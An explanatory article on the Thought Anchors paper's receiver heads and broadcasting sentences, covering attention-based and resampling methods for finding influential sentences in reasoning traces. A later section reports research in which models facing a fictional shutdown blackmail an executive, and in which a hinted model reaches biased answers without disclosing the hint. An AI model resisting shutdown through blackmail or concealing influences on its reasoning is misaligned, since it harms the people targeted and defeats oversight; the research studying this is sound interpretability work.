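# Receiver heads and broadcasting sentences in the Thought Anchors paper

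## What are receiver heads and broadcasting sentences?

A receiver head is an attention head that concentrates its attention on a few earlier sentences. A language model has many attention heads, which are small components through which it draws on earlier text. A broadcasting sentence receives an unusually large amount of attention from later sentences through receiver heads. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses both terms in a study of reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The study aims to find which sentences in the trace steer the rest.

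In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, for a total of 20. It then rechecks this by converting the number to decimal. It writes down the sum 6×16⁴ + 6×16³ + 6×16² + 6×16¹ + 6×16⁰, adds "Let me compute each term:", and does the arithmetic over the next dozen sentences, getting 419,430. That number lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it has 19 binary digits. The first answer was one too high because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits.

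A broadcasting sentence is one that receives high attention from the rest of the reasoning trace through receiver heads, the same few attention heads that keep attending to it as the model writes on. One example is "Let me compute each term:", which receives this attention even though it contains no number or result and might seem easy to cut.

### Attention heads and attention weights

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They produce one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Most current language models are transformers, in which every token passes through a stack of layers, each containing multiple attention heads that work in parallel. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, then gathers information from them in proportion to the weights.

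The weights are never negative, and for each token they sum to 1. If α(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j, then

α(i, 1) + α(i, 2) + … + α(i, i) = 1.

Because a head's total attention is fixed, it can give one sentence more only by giving the others less. The traces in the paper average about 4,200 tokens and 144 sentences. By the end of such a trace, a head that spread its attention evenly would give each sentence about 0.7% of the total. Many heads come fairly close to this diffuse pattern, but receiver heads show tall spikes of attention at a handful of sentences.

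A receiver head is part of the model, whereas a broadcasting sentence is part of a particular text. For example, head 6 in layer 36, which Bogdan and colleagues use as their illustration, operates at every token of every trace, but the sentences it focuses on differ from one trace to the next. Both terms are matters of degree. Thought Anchors ranks heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest, but sets no threshold for counting as a receiver head. Depending on the analysis, it uses the 16, 32 or 64 highest-ranked heads.

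### Why the sentence is the unit

Much research on the internals of language models examines a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Researchers trace how information moves between layers and which components affect the output. But a reasoning model runs thousands of forward passes to produce one answer, and each token it generates becomes input to later passes. Explaining only one pass leaves out most of what led to the answer, and explaining all of them would produce too much detail to follow.

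Bogdan and colleagues therefore study sentences, which are larger units than tokens. They argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token, and that sentence boundaries often match the boundaries a language model chooses when dividing a trace into steps. A paragraph is more likely to combine several steps. They also had reason to expect sentences to differ in importance. Earlier studies they cite found that many sentences in a chain of thought can be removed or changed with little effect on accuracy, and that sentences in which a model reconsiders its own conclusions tend to improve the final answer.

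Sentences are still a rough unit. In the binary-digits trace, "So, the number is:" counts as one sentence and the sum that completes it as another, although together they make a single statement. Two sentences after "Let me compute each term:", the model works out 16², 16³ and 16⁴ in a single sentence. Any score that averages over sentences treats these pieces equally.

### The paper and its three methods

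Paul Bogdan of Duke University and Uzay Macar of Aiphabet share first authorship of *Thought Anchors*. Neel Nanda was the main supervisor, and Arthur Conmy, the other senior author, proposed the resampling method. The work came out of ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a mentorship programme for people entering AI safety research. The paper appeared in June 2025, and an October 2025 revision was marked as under review for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

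The paper approaches the importance of a sentence in three ways:

- Resampling has the model continue the trace 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, and compares the final answers.
- Attention aggregation averages attention weights over whole sentences in order to find the heads that concentrate on a few sentences, and the sentences they concentrate on.
- Attention suppression blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how far the model's predictions for each later sentence shift.

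Receiver heads and broadcasting sentences are identified through attention aggregation. This takes the least compute of the three methods because it only reads weights that the model already computes. Resampling and attention suppression both change something and measure the effect, so they can provide causal evidence that attention weights alone cannot.

The paper's wording changed between its June and October versions. In the June abstract, "broadcasting" sentences receive disproportionate attention through "receiver" heads. The October abstract mentions only "specialized attention heads" that attend from later sentences to thought anchors, the paper's name for sentences with outsized influence. The body of the October version keeps the older terms, so the change does not signal that the concepts were abandoned. The June abstract names planning and backtracking sentences as the ones that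 matter most. The October abstract replaces backtracking with uncertainty management, a wider category that covers both backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake") and plain expressions of doubt.

### Model, problems and sentence categories

The main experiments in the June 2025 version use DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters. "Distill" means that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an existing Qwen model further on text from R1, its much larger reasoning model. The 14B model has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each, for a total of 1,920 heads.

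The problems come from MATH, a dataset of competition-style math questions. Bogdan and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and chose ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each, they generated one trace that ended in the correct answer and one that did not. Problems that the model solves only some of the time are useful here because if it always reached the same answer, no single sentence could make much difference to that answer.

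The resulting 20 traces average 144.2 sentences (95% confidence interval: 116.7 to 171.8), for a total of nearly 2,900. But they come from only ten questions in one subject, and sentences from the same trace are not independent. "Thought Anchors" also leaves out the end of each trace, after the point where more than 98% of resampled continuations give the same answer, because it treats the answer as settled by then.

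To compare kinds of sentences, the paper sorts them into eight categories by their function in the reasoning, building on an earlier scheme by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues. It illustrates the categories with a problem about the area of a circle.

| Category | Function | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Reading or rephrasing the problem | "I need to find the area of a circle with radius 5 cm." | 2.4% |
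| Plan generation | Stating or choosing a plan of action | "I'll solve this by applying the area formula." | 15.5% |
| Fact retrieval | Recalling facts, formulas or details without computation | "The formula for the area of a circle is A = πr²." | 20.1% |
| Active computation | Algebra, calculation and other manipulation | "Substituting r = 5: A = π × 5² = 25π." | 32.7% |
| Uncertainty management | Expressing confusion, re-evaluating, backtracking | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier. Let me reconsider…" | 14.0% |
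| Result consolidation | Gathering or summarising intermediate results | "So the area is 25π square cm…" | – |
| Self checking | Verifying earlier steps | "Let me verify: πr² = π × 5² = 25π. Correct." | – |
| Final answer emission | Stating the final answer | "Therefore, the answer is…" | 0.7% |

Computation is the largest category by a wide margin. Plan generation and uncertainty management, which the paper describes as the most influential categories, together make up just under 30% of the sentences. Result consolidation and self checking account for most of the remaining 15% or so.

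OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the labels. It received the problem, the complete trace divided into sentences, a description of each category, and an "unknown" label for sentences that fitted none of them. Many of its labels seem right, such as plan generation for "Let me compute each term:", although that plan covers only the next few lines. Others are debatable. Near the end of the same trace, the reasoning model finds the reason for its earlier error and writes, "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." GPT-4o labelled this plan generation too, though it reads more like an explanation. It labelled "Let me check that." as uncertainty management, but "Wait, let me check my calculations again." as self checking. Small differences between similar categories therefore deserve some caution.

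One test suggests that the categories correspond to something inside the model. Bogdan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a sentence's label from the model's last-layer activity, averaged over the sentence's tokens. They put each trace entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so the classifier was never tested on a trace it had partly seen. It reached a macro-F1 score of 0.71, where a perfect classifier would score 1. This measure penalises both missed sentences and false alarms, and gives each category equal weight. The classifier recognised 79% of uncertainty management sentences and 74% of active computation sentences. Part of this success may come from surface features, since a sentence that begins with "Wait" is easy to classify and the test does not separate wording from function.

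### Attention and influence

A thought anchor is a sentence with outsized influence on the later reasoning or the final answer. A broadcasting sentence is defined by the attention it receives. The claim that the same sentences tend to be both is empirical, and it might not hold in every setting.

Bogdan and colleagues hypothesize that important sentences may attract more attention from later ones, which would be a plausible route for their influence. They acknowledge that attention weights do not by themselves establish a causal connection. Their terminology is less careful in places, as when they call the attention a sentence receives through receiver heads a "mechanistic measure of importance", which makes it easy to forget that causal importance has to be measured separately.

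The attention a sentence receives could differ from its influence in at least two ways. First, many later sentences may attend to a sentence that the model would have replaced with something equivalent if it had been missing. "Let me compute each term:" could be an example, since a model that has just written out a sum of five terms is likely to compute them whatever it writes next. Second, a sentence may turn the reasoning in a new direction but receive little attention afterward, because the later steps draw on its consequences. In the binary-digits trace, the sentence with the greatest effect on the final answer comes seven sentences earlier, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal.

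Later work sometimes conflates the concepts. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on preventing others from training their own models on a reasoning model's traces, scores each sentence by the attention it receives through receiver heads and treats the high-scoring sentences as thought anchors. It reports that many of these anchors are planning or self-reflective sentences. Because the anchors were selected by attention, this result shows which kinds of sentences receive attention but is not independent evidence that they influence the answer.

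The overlap may be slight outside mathematics. In experiments on legal reasoning, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* reports only a weak correlation between attention weights and causal importance. Most of the influential sentences retrieved facts, and planning mattered less. Legal judgments may depend more on facts than mathematics problems do, so the type of sentence that anchors a trace may vary with the task. The weak correlation is a bigger problem than this variation for anyone who wants to use receiver heads as a shortcut for finding thought anchors.

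## How are receiver heads found?

Bogdan and colleagues rank every attention head in the model by how unevenly it attends to the earlier sentences of a reasoning trace. The procedure uses only attention weights and sentence boundaries, so it does not depend on what any sentence means. The paper's figures in this section come from the June 2025 version.

### From attention weights to sentence scores

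In a trace of average length, each head has almost nine million attention weights. The first step reduces them to one number for each pair of sentences. If sentence a comes after sentence b, S(a, b) is the mean of the weights from every token in a to every token in b. A trace of 144 sentences has about 10,300 such pairs.

Taking a mean stops long sentences from scoring high just because they have more tokens, but it can also put them at a disadvantage. Suppose every token in a later sentence gives a weight of 0.2 to one token in an earlier sentence and nothing to the rest of it. The entry is 0.04 if the earlier sentence has five tokens, but only 0.01 if it has 20. A short sentence such as "Let me compute each term:" could benefit from this.

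The entries form a grid, with a row for each attending sentence and a column for each sentence that receives attention. The second step averages each column over the later sentences, which lie below the grid's diagonal. This gives the vertical attention score, the average attention that one head gives a sentence from all sufficiently later sentences:

V(b) = mean of S(a, b) over all a ≥ b + 4.

The name fits because a sentence that receives attention from most of the later text appears as a vertical stripe in a plot of the grid.

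The average leaves out nearby sentences to focus on distant connections, but the paper describes the cutoff in two ways. The main text includes pairs "at least four sentences apart", as in the formula above. The appendices omit the four nearest sentences, so the average would start at the fifth. For example, "Let me compute each term:" is sentence 20 in its transcript, and only the main text's rule would count sentence 24, where the model works out 6 × 16³. One extra sentence makes little difference to an average over a hundred or more, but it matters more near the end of a trace, where a score may depend on only one or two later sentences. The last four sentences get no score under either rule.

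### Kurtosis

Each head now has one score for every sentence, apart from the last few. Kurtosis condenses these scores into a single number, which is high for a spiky head such as head 6 in layer 36 and lower for a head with flatter scores. For n scores v₁ to vₙ with mean m,

kurtosis = [(1/n) Σ(vᵢ − m)⁴] / [(1/n) Σ(vᵢ − m)²]².

Kurtosis raises each score's deviation from the mean to the fourth power, so a few scores far from the mean can dominate the result. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some software subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution has a value of 0, but this does not affect the ranking of heads.

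A simplified case shows how the measure behaves. Suppose a head gives k of n sentences the same high score and the others zero. With p = k/n, the formula becomes

kurtosis = (1 − 3p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p)).

| Sentences with the high score | Sentences in total | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98 |
| 2 | 100 | 48 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 99 | 100 | 98 |

The formula no longer contains the size of the high score, so kurtosis does not depend on how much total attention the head gives these sentences. A head that gave 99% of its attention to the sentence being written and the four before it, and 1% to a single distant sentence, would have the same kurtosis as a head that gave that distant sentence nearly all its attention.

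The last row of the table looks odd, because a head that attends equally to 99 sentences and skips one is hardly selective. In the formula, a score far below the rest has the same effect as one equally far above them. This is unlikely to affect the top of the ranking much, because attention weights cannot fall below zero and most are small, which leaves far more room for high outliers than for low ones. The plots of the highest-ranked heads also show spikes.

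Trace length has a larger effect. When a single sentence receives all the attention in a trace of n sentences, kurtosis is about n − 2, so the same behaviour scores 18 in a trace of 20 sentences and 142 in one of 144. The ranking within one model is still fair because every head processes the same traces. But long traces can count for more in the average because they allow much higher values, and raw kurtosis is a poor basis for comparing models whose traces differ in length.

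The result also depends on how the text is divided into sentences. Suppose a head in a 100-sentence trace attended equally to two sentences, "So, the number is:" and the sum that completes it, and to no others. Its kurtosis would be 48. Merging the two sentences would raise it to 97, although the head's behaviour would be the same. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), which applies the procedure to two small models, warns about both problems and notes that it did not match the length of the models' traces.

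### Ranking the heads

Bogdan and colleagues compute each head's kurtosis separately for each of their 20 traces, then rank all 1,920 heads by their average kurtosis. The number of top-ranked heads they treat as receiver heads varies by analysis. They use the top 16 to compare categories of sentences and to test whether receiver heads agree with one another, the top 32 in the binary-digits case study, and the top 64 to compare attention with the resampling results.

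The cutoff can affect how clear a result looks. When Bogdan and colleagues repeated the category comparison on a second model, they used 64 heads instead of 16 because the differences between categories were more pronounced. The same categories ranked highest with either number, so the choice probably did not create the pattern.

A percentage cutoff avoids choosing a number for each analysis, but it fixes in advance how many receiver heads a model will have. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* counts the top 1% of heads as receiver heads, which gives 3 of 272 in one model and 12 of 1,152 in the other. Any model would have receiver heads by this definition, even one whose heads all spread their attention widely.

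A sentence's receiver-head score is its vertical attention score averaged over the top 16 heads, and broadcasting sentences are those with unusually high scores. A head's total amount of attention doesn't affect whether it is chosen, but it does affect these scores. A head with very little distant attention adds little to any sentence's score, however high its kurtosis. Including such heads therefore does limited harm, although they still take up places among the 16 and lower every sentence's average.

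Two papers from September 2026 on how language models count and gather evidence use other measures. *Counting on Thinking* uses normalised entropy, which runs from 0 when all of a head's attention falls on one token to 1 when the head spreads it evenly. For the sentences in the table, this measure would be 0 for a head that attends to a single sentence, whether the trace had 20 sentences or 100, and almost 1 for the head that attends to 99 sentences out of 100, correctly marking it as diffuse. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* measures the total attention that a head gives to the relevant items separately from how evenly the head divides it among them. That would distinguish a head that sends 1% of its attention to one distant sentence from a head that sends 90%.

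*Counting on Thinking* also chooses its heads on one part of the data and evaluates them on another, but Bogdan and colleagues appear to rank the heads and score the sentences on the same 20 traces. The risk of circularity is modest because kurtosis measures how sharply a head focuses, not which sentences it focuses on.

### Do the same heads stand out on different problems?

If receiver heads are a stable part of the model, a head that scores high on some problems should also score high on others. Bogdan and colleagues tested this by splitting the problems in half and computing each head's average kurtosis on each half. The two sets of averages had a correlation of .67. Each half contains only about five problems, so a ranking based on all ten should be more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard correction for this, gives a reliability of 2 × .67 / (1 + .67), or about .80, for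 the full set.

That is good evidence that concentrated attention is partly a lasting property of a head. But the correlation covers all 1,920 heads, most of which are not receiver heads by any cutoff. It does not show how many of the top 16 heads on one half of the problems would be in the top 16 on the other half. Thought Anchors acknowledges that the heads with the narrowest focus vary somewhat between traces. All ten problems are mathematical, so the test cannot show whether the same heads would stand out on other kinds of text.

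### Do receiver heads pick the same sentences?

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether different receiver heads focus on the same sentences. For each pair among the top 16 heads, they correlated the two heads' vertical attention scores across the sentences of a trace, then averaged over traces. The mean correlation was .60, compared with .45 among randomly selected heads.

Thought Anchors calls the correlation of .60 large and consistent with the idea that some sentences are important and that receiver heads identify them. But two random heads, chosen without regard to kurtosis, also agree considerably. This weakens the interpretation, because much of the agreement between receiver heads may come from something that affects nearly all heads.

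The remaining gap of .15 is hard to interpret. Receiver heads in this model are more common in late layers, and heads in similar layers receive similar information, so receiver heads might agree more than random heads for that reason alone. Bogdan and colleagues matched the comparison heads by layer in a separate experiment that disables heads, but they describe the comparison heads in this test only as randomly selected.

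The two correlations may also reflect different kinds of agreement. When scores have a few tall spikes, the correlation depends mostly on whether the spikes coincide. For example, two heads that each focus equally on five sentences out of 100, and share three of them, correlate at .58. Heads with flatter scores can reach .45 without sharing any spikes, if their scores rise and fall gently together across the trace. The gap may therefore understate how distinctive the receiver heads' agreement is. Counting the top sentences each pair of heads shares would compare their agreement more directly.

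### How position affects the scores

The position of each sentence in the trace could make almost any two heads agree. Bogdan and colleagues list this among the paper's limitations and devote an appendix to it. They describe two opposing effects.

The first is dilution, which lowers the scores of later sentences. A token has a limited amount of attention to divide among earlier sentences, and the number of those sentences grows as the trace gets longer. In the appendix's example, there might be only two broadcasting sentences by sentence 20, each receiving half of the attention from the next few sentences. By sentence 100 there could be ten, each receiving a tenth. Sentence 20 therefore has an early period of high attention that sentence 100 never gets.

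This effect can be large even for a head that divides its attention evenly among all the sentences so far. In a trace of 120 sentences of equal length, such a head would give sentence 20 a vertical attention score nearly twice that of sentence 100. The scores of two such heads would also correlate perfectly, even though neither head singles out any sentence. This could explain some of the .45 agreement among random heads.

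The second effect, proximity, raises the scores of later sentences. Heads tend to attend more to recent text, and a sentence near the end of a trace is followed only by nearby sentences. In a trace of 120 sentences, the text after sentence 100 is at most 20 sentences away from it, while the text after sentence 20 can be up to 100 sentences away. Leaving out the four nearest sentences removes only part of this advantage.

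Bogdan and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect dilution and proximity to cancel out. They considered weighting the attention scores by position but decided against it because they found no sign in exploratory checks that position overturned any of their findings. They do not describe these checks in detail, so readers have to take the result largely on trust.

The problem is more serious for comparing sentences than for finding heads. If a head spreads its attention evenly, its scores change gradually with position, which is not enough to produce very high kurtosis. In a trace of 144 sentences, its kurtosis would be only about 5. But position could distort a comparison between categories of sentences, because some categories cluster in particular parts of a trace. For example, problem setup mostly comes at the beginning and self-checking mostly in the second half.

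Causal masking, which stops a token from attending to later ones, can also bias attention. According to MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, this masking can draw attention to the beginning of a text even when the beginning matters little to the meaning, and additional layers amplify the effect. An early sentence could therefore receive high attention partly because of its position.

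### Real and shuffled reasoning

Reordering the same sentences is one way to separate the effects of content and position. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with three open models on five tasks, using 50 examples per task. They measured attention from the final-answer token to the reasoning text, first with the model's real reasoning and then with its sentences randomly shuffled. They treat the attention that remains after shuffling as positional, because it cannot depend on the order of the argument.

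The results varied widely between models. On grade-school mathematics problems, the attention measure for Qwen3-8B was 26% with the real reasoning and 19% with the shuffled version. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it was 23% with both. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and so closely related to the model in *Thought Anchors*, it was 9% with the real reasoning and 3% with the shuffled version. The same model had the largest difference of all when judging the sentiment of reviews, with 26% for the real reasoning and 7% for the shuffled version.

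Basu and Chakraborty treat a difference of at least 7 percentage points as a sign that the model responds to the content of its reasoning. They chose this threshold after seeing where the results divided. No model reached it on medical questions. Attention to reasoning text therefore seems to depend partly on position, but less so in the model trained for reasoning than in the smallest one.

This experiment does not show that receiver heads respond to position, because it measures attention from a single token to the reasoning text as a whole, without separating individual heads or sentences. Receiver heads could follow content closely even if most other heads did not. Shuffling the sentences would also test receiver heads directly. If the spikes in a head's scores moved with the sentences, the head would be responding to their content, whereas spikes that stayed at the same places in the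 trace would mean it was responding to position.

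## Do planning and backtracking sentences anchor later reasoning?

Bogdan and colleagues compared the average receiver-head scores of sentence categories in mathematical reasoning and found the highest for plan generation, uncertainty management and self checking. Active computation, the largest category, received very little attention from these heads. Their second model was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller one that DeepSeek built from Meta's Llama. In that model, plan generation, uncertainty management and self checking each scored significantly higher than both fact retrieval and active computation (six paired t-tests, p ≤ .01), although the gaps look smaller on a plot.

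To test whether these sentences also anchor the reasoning, one needs a measure of influence that makes no use of attention.

### Measuring influence by resampling

Counterfactual importance is how much the distribution of final answers changes when a sentence with a different meaning takes the original's place. Bogdan and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation begins with a replacement for the missing sentence.
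2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and again let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations whose replacement differs in meaning from the original. A separate model turns both sentences into vectors, and they count as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8.
4. Compare the answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If P(a) is the share of answer a without the original sentence and Q(a) its share with the sentence in place, then

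importance = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)],

summed over all answers. Suppose 20% of continuations reach the right answer without a sentence and 70% with it, and the rest all give the same wrong answer. The importance is about 0.53. A sentence that did the reverse, cutting the share of right answers from 80% to 30%, would also score 0.53. A thought anchor can therefore be a mistake.

Plan generation and uncertainty management sentences had higher counterfactual importance than fact retrieval and active computation sentences in both the Qwen and Llama models. Among the rarer categories, problem setup scored fairly high, self checking lower, and final answer emission lowest of all.

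The filter in step 3 leaves less data for computations than for plans and doubts, because the model tends to write the same calculation again. The threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity, so about half of replacements pass across all categories. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements remain. Small samples tend to increase KL divergence, which would inflate the estimates for computation. Computation still ranks low, so this noise probably does not explain the result.

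The evidence for backtracking is weaker because the paper gives one average for the whole uncertainty management category, which combines backtracking with plain expressions of doubt.

### Why forced answers favour computation

An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model before and after it and make the model answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues also did this, adding "Therefore, the final answer is" and collecting 100 answers at each point. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after it. Active computation sentences rank highest by this measure.

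The two methods give different results because they attribute the answer to different steps in the reasoning. When a model has only decided to convert a number to decimal, it cannot yet give the result, so a forced answer hardly changes. The forced answer changes after the model writes out the arithmetic. But the earlier decision already made that arithmetic very likely, so resampling attributes the answer to the decision.

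A sentence can have low counterfactual importance and still be necessary. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model working through a logical expression that it can reliably solve. Each intermediate step may be necessary, but no step appears to matter because resampling from any point leads to the same answer. The claim that planning sentences matter most should therefore be read more narrowly, as saying that resampling changes the model's answer most at those sentences.

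### How well do attention and influence agree?

To compare the methods sentence by sentence, Bogdan and colleagues estimated how much each sentence's presence raised or lowered the probability that each later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, would appear. They then averaged the sizes of these changes, leaving out the nearest sentences as they did when measuring attention.

In one trace, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. After reaching a difference of 89, it writes, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of five later checking sentences by 25 to 32 percentage points each. The correct difference is 90, because the model had missed one 4 in the units place. It never found the error, so its answer remained wrong.

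Receiver-head scores had a mean Spearman correlation of .22 with this downstream effect (95% confidence interval .17 to .30). The correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so a relationship very likely exists, but it is weak. If both scores were normally distributed, the sentence with the higher receiver-head score in a random pair would have the larger downstream effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

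Another test, attention suppression, hides one sentence from all later ones and measures how the model's predictions shift. The model reprocesses a finished trace, so the text in between stays fixed. The method is therefore meant to isolate a sentence's direct effect, whereas resampling also captures effects that pass through other sentences. Its main weakness is that the model doesn't normally process text with hidden sentences, so some of the shift may be a reaction to the masking itself.

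| Measures compared | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and resampling | .22 | .17 to .30 |
| Receiver-head score and suppression | .19 | .10 to .28 |
| Resampling and suppression, all sentence pairs | .20 | .12 to .27 |
| Resampling and suppression, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | .34 | .27 to .40 |

The two causal methods agree with each other about as weakly as attention agrees with either of them, except at short range. So attention's limits as a measure don't fully explain its low figures. Resampling is noisy, and direct and total effects can differ. The weak agreement between the causal methods also means there is no settled standard for validating receiver heads.

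Correlations of this size support using attention as a first filter over many traces, since attention weights take almost no extra compute, while fully resampling an average trace takes about 14,400 continuations. The correlations do not justify concluding that the most attended sentence in a single trace steered the reasoning. They also do not control for sentence category or position, so part of the agreement could arise because planning sentences score high on both measures.

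Self-checking sentences receive a lot of attention but have low counterfactual importance, the clearest such mismatch of any category. They mostly come in the second half of a trace, when the answer is often nearly settled, and many only confirm a result the model already had. Later sentences may still attend to a check for its result.

### The hexadecimal example

The methods pick out different sentences in the trace about how many binary digits the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. The model reaches its first answer, 20, at sentence 8, and it is wrong. The share of continuations that end in the right answer, 19, falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12.

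That stretch includes two expressions of doubt. At sentence 9 the model writes, "Wait, is that always the case?" and then concludes that it probably is. Sentence 12 raises the possibility of a leading zero, which is the actual source of the error. Neither doubt stops the decline. The share of right answers jumps only at sentence 13, where the model proposes calculating the number's decimal value. In this trace the plan reversed the decline, although the doubt may have prompted the plan.

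The paper lists five replacements that the model produced for sentence 13. In the two that led to the right answer, the model proposes converting the number to decimal or converting it step by step. One of the three that failed starts by writing the first digit as 0110, which keeps the misleading zero. Forcing an immediate answer does not reveal this change in direction, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

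Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The examples that the first authors give of sentences with high receiver-head attention are all later:

| Sentence | Text | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | "Let me compute each term:" | Plan generation |
| 34 | "Now, to find out how many bits this number requires…" | Fact retrieval |
| 42 | "Wait, but earlier I thought it would be 20 bits…" | Uncertainty management |
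| 46 | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." | Self checking |
| 59 | "That seems correct." | Result consolidation |
| 64 | "But wait, when I thought about each hex digit being 4 bits…" | Uncertainty management |

These are examples, not a complete ranking, so the absence of sentence 13 does not prove that it receives little attention. Most of the listed sentences start or end a stretch of work, and Bogdan and colleagues use such sentences to divide the trace into chunks. Knowing where the chunks begin is useful, but it does not show that the solution depended on sentence 13.

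Attention suppression reveals further links between sentences. Blocking attention to sentence 12, the doubt about leading zeros, markedly affects sentence 43, which says the count is now 19 bits, and sentence 66, which suggests that leading zeros do not count. Bogdan and colleagues interpret this as a self-correction pattern, in which two conflicting results lead the model to look for an explanation.

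Shared wording may account for some of this. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, who adapted the paper's methods to legal reasoning, found several long-range links between sentences that repeated the same phrases, and they suspected simple copying. Sentence 12 contains the only mention of a leading zero before sentence 66, so hiding it would make those words harder to predict there, whether or not the model was resolving a conflict.

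### Does the category predict influence?

Later studies of mathematical reasoning support the idea that influence is concentrated in a few places, but give less support to the idea that those places can be identified by sentence category.

Du and colleagues used 50 continuations per step to measure how much each step changed the probability of the final answer, and called a step consequential if they were confident that the change exceeded 10 percentage points. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and even fewer were in the model's longer "thinking" mode. In that mode, uncertainty management and active computation steps were the most often consequential in correct responses. *Thought Anchors* also finds uncertainty management important, but it ranks active computation low.

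Differences between the studies could explain this conflict. Du and colleagues split the text at blank lines rather than sentences, used a much smaller model, and did not filter out replacements similar in meaning to the original text. They also counted large changes instead of averaging all changes. A small model may make more arithmetic mistakes, in which case a correct calculation would improve its chances of reaching the right answer. Their objections to the earlier measure also have some merit, because KL divergence ignores direction and can rise when probability moves between two irrelevant answers.

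Thought Anchors also describes two steps from one geometry solution that read almost alike. Both begin with "Alternatively" and suggest that the model has made an error, so a category label cannot distinguish them. The first left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the second, which found a sign error in a point's coordinates, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, tracked how the probability of a correct answer changed as models reasoned through competition problems. They found that it rose sharply at mathematical insights, such as noticing that a problem is symmetric in x and y, and at seemingly trivial calculations that the model found hard. It dropped steeply when a model left a promising route for a dead end. Reconsidering can therefore hurt as well as help, and how hard a step is for a particular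 model may matter more than the step's function.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often move from short-lived guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. The later steps don't change the answer's probability, which fits the low counterfactual importance of self-checking. But their method reads the model's current answer after each step, much as forced answering does. In the hexadecimal trace, it could detect when 19 appears but miss the earlier decision that made 19 likely.

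### Blackmail, hints and legal cases

The role of planning is less consistent outside mathematics. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) resampled the reasoning of four models in a fictional scenario where an AI system facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. Ordinary counterfactual importance was roughly equal across sentence categories. Because a model can restore a deleted plan a few sentences later, the paper also used a stricter measure that counts only continuations in which the deleted idea never returns. On this measure, planning sentences stood out, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect.

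The stricter measure's result follows partly from how the measure is defined. A continuation that never again mentions threatening to expose an affair is unlikely to end in blackmail, regardless of why the idea is absent. The finding is better evidence that blackmail rarely happens without an explicit plan than that any one planning sentence causes it.

In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues used the same 14B model as *Thought Anchors*. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a wrong answer more likely. For each question, they took a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They put progressively longer portions of the trace into a prompt with no hint and had the model continue from the end of each portion 100 times.

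The rate of hinted answers usually rose gradually. No single sentence accounted for the bias, so a search for one anchor would have missed most of it. The bias still involved backtracking, since the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. A bias can work by making many small reconsiderations less likely, and a method that scores only the sentences present in a trace will miss the absent ones.

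The finding that facts matter more than plans in legal reasoning comes from a five-day project at ARENA, an AI safety training programme. JeaniceK and colleagues built 92 fictional criminal cases and resampled the 18 on which a model's verdicts were most divided. The models wrote many sentences that recalled facts, so these sentences could make up most of a list of anchors without being more influential on average.

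The correlation between attention and influence in that project was .23, almost the same as in *Thought Anchors*, and most anchors received below-average attention. This is a limited test of receiver heads because it used average attention, which mostly went to recent sentences. The project found receiver heads in legal traces but did not compare their scores with the resampling results.

One of the main takeaways in Macar and colleagues' March 2026 slides is that attention-based and resampling methods converge on the same sentences. JeaniceK and colleagues found very little overlap between their measures, although they ran them on different models and inspected only some traces closely. Correlations were near .2 even in the original study, so "converge" is too strong.

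### Predicting importance from activations

A model's internal activity might be a better guide to a sentence's importance than the sentence's category or the attention it receives. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict resampling-based importance from a model's activations. The probes identified important sentences reliably, with a tiny fraction of the computation that resampling needs. The paper argues that importance must therefore reflect something real in the model's computation, not just how researchers measure it.

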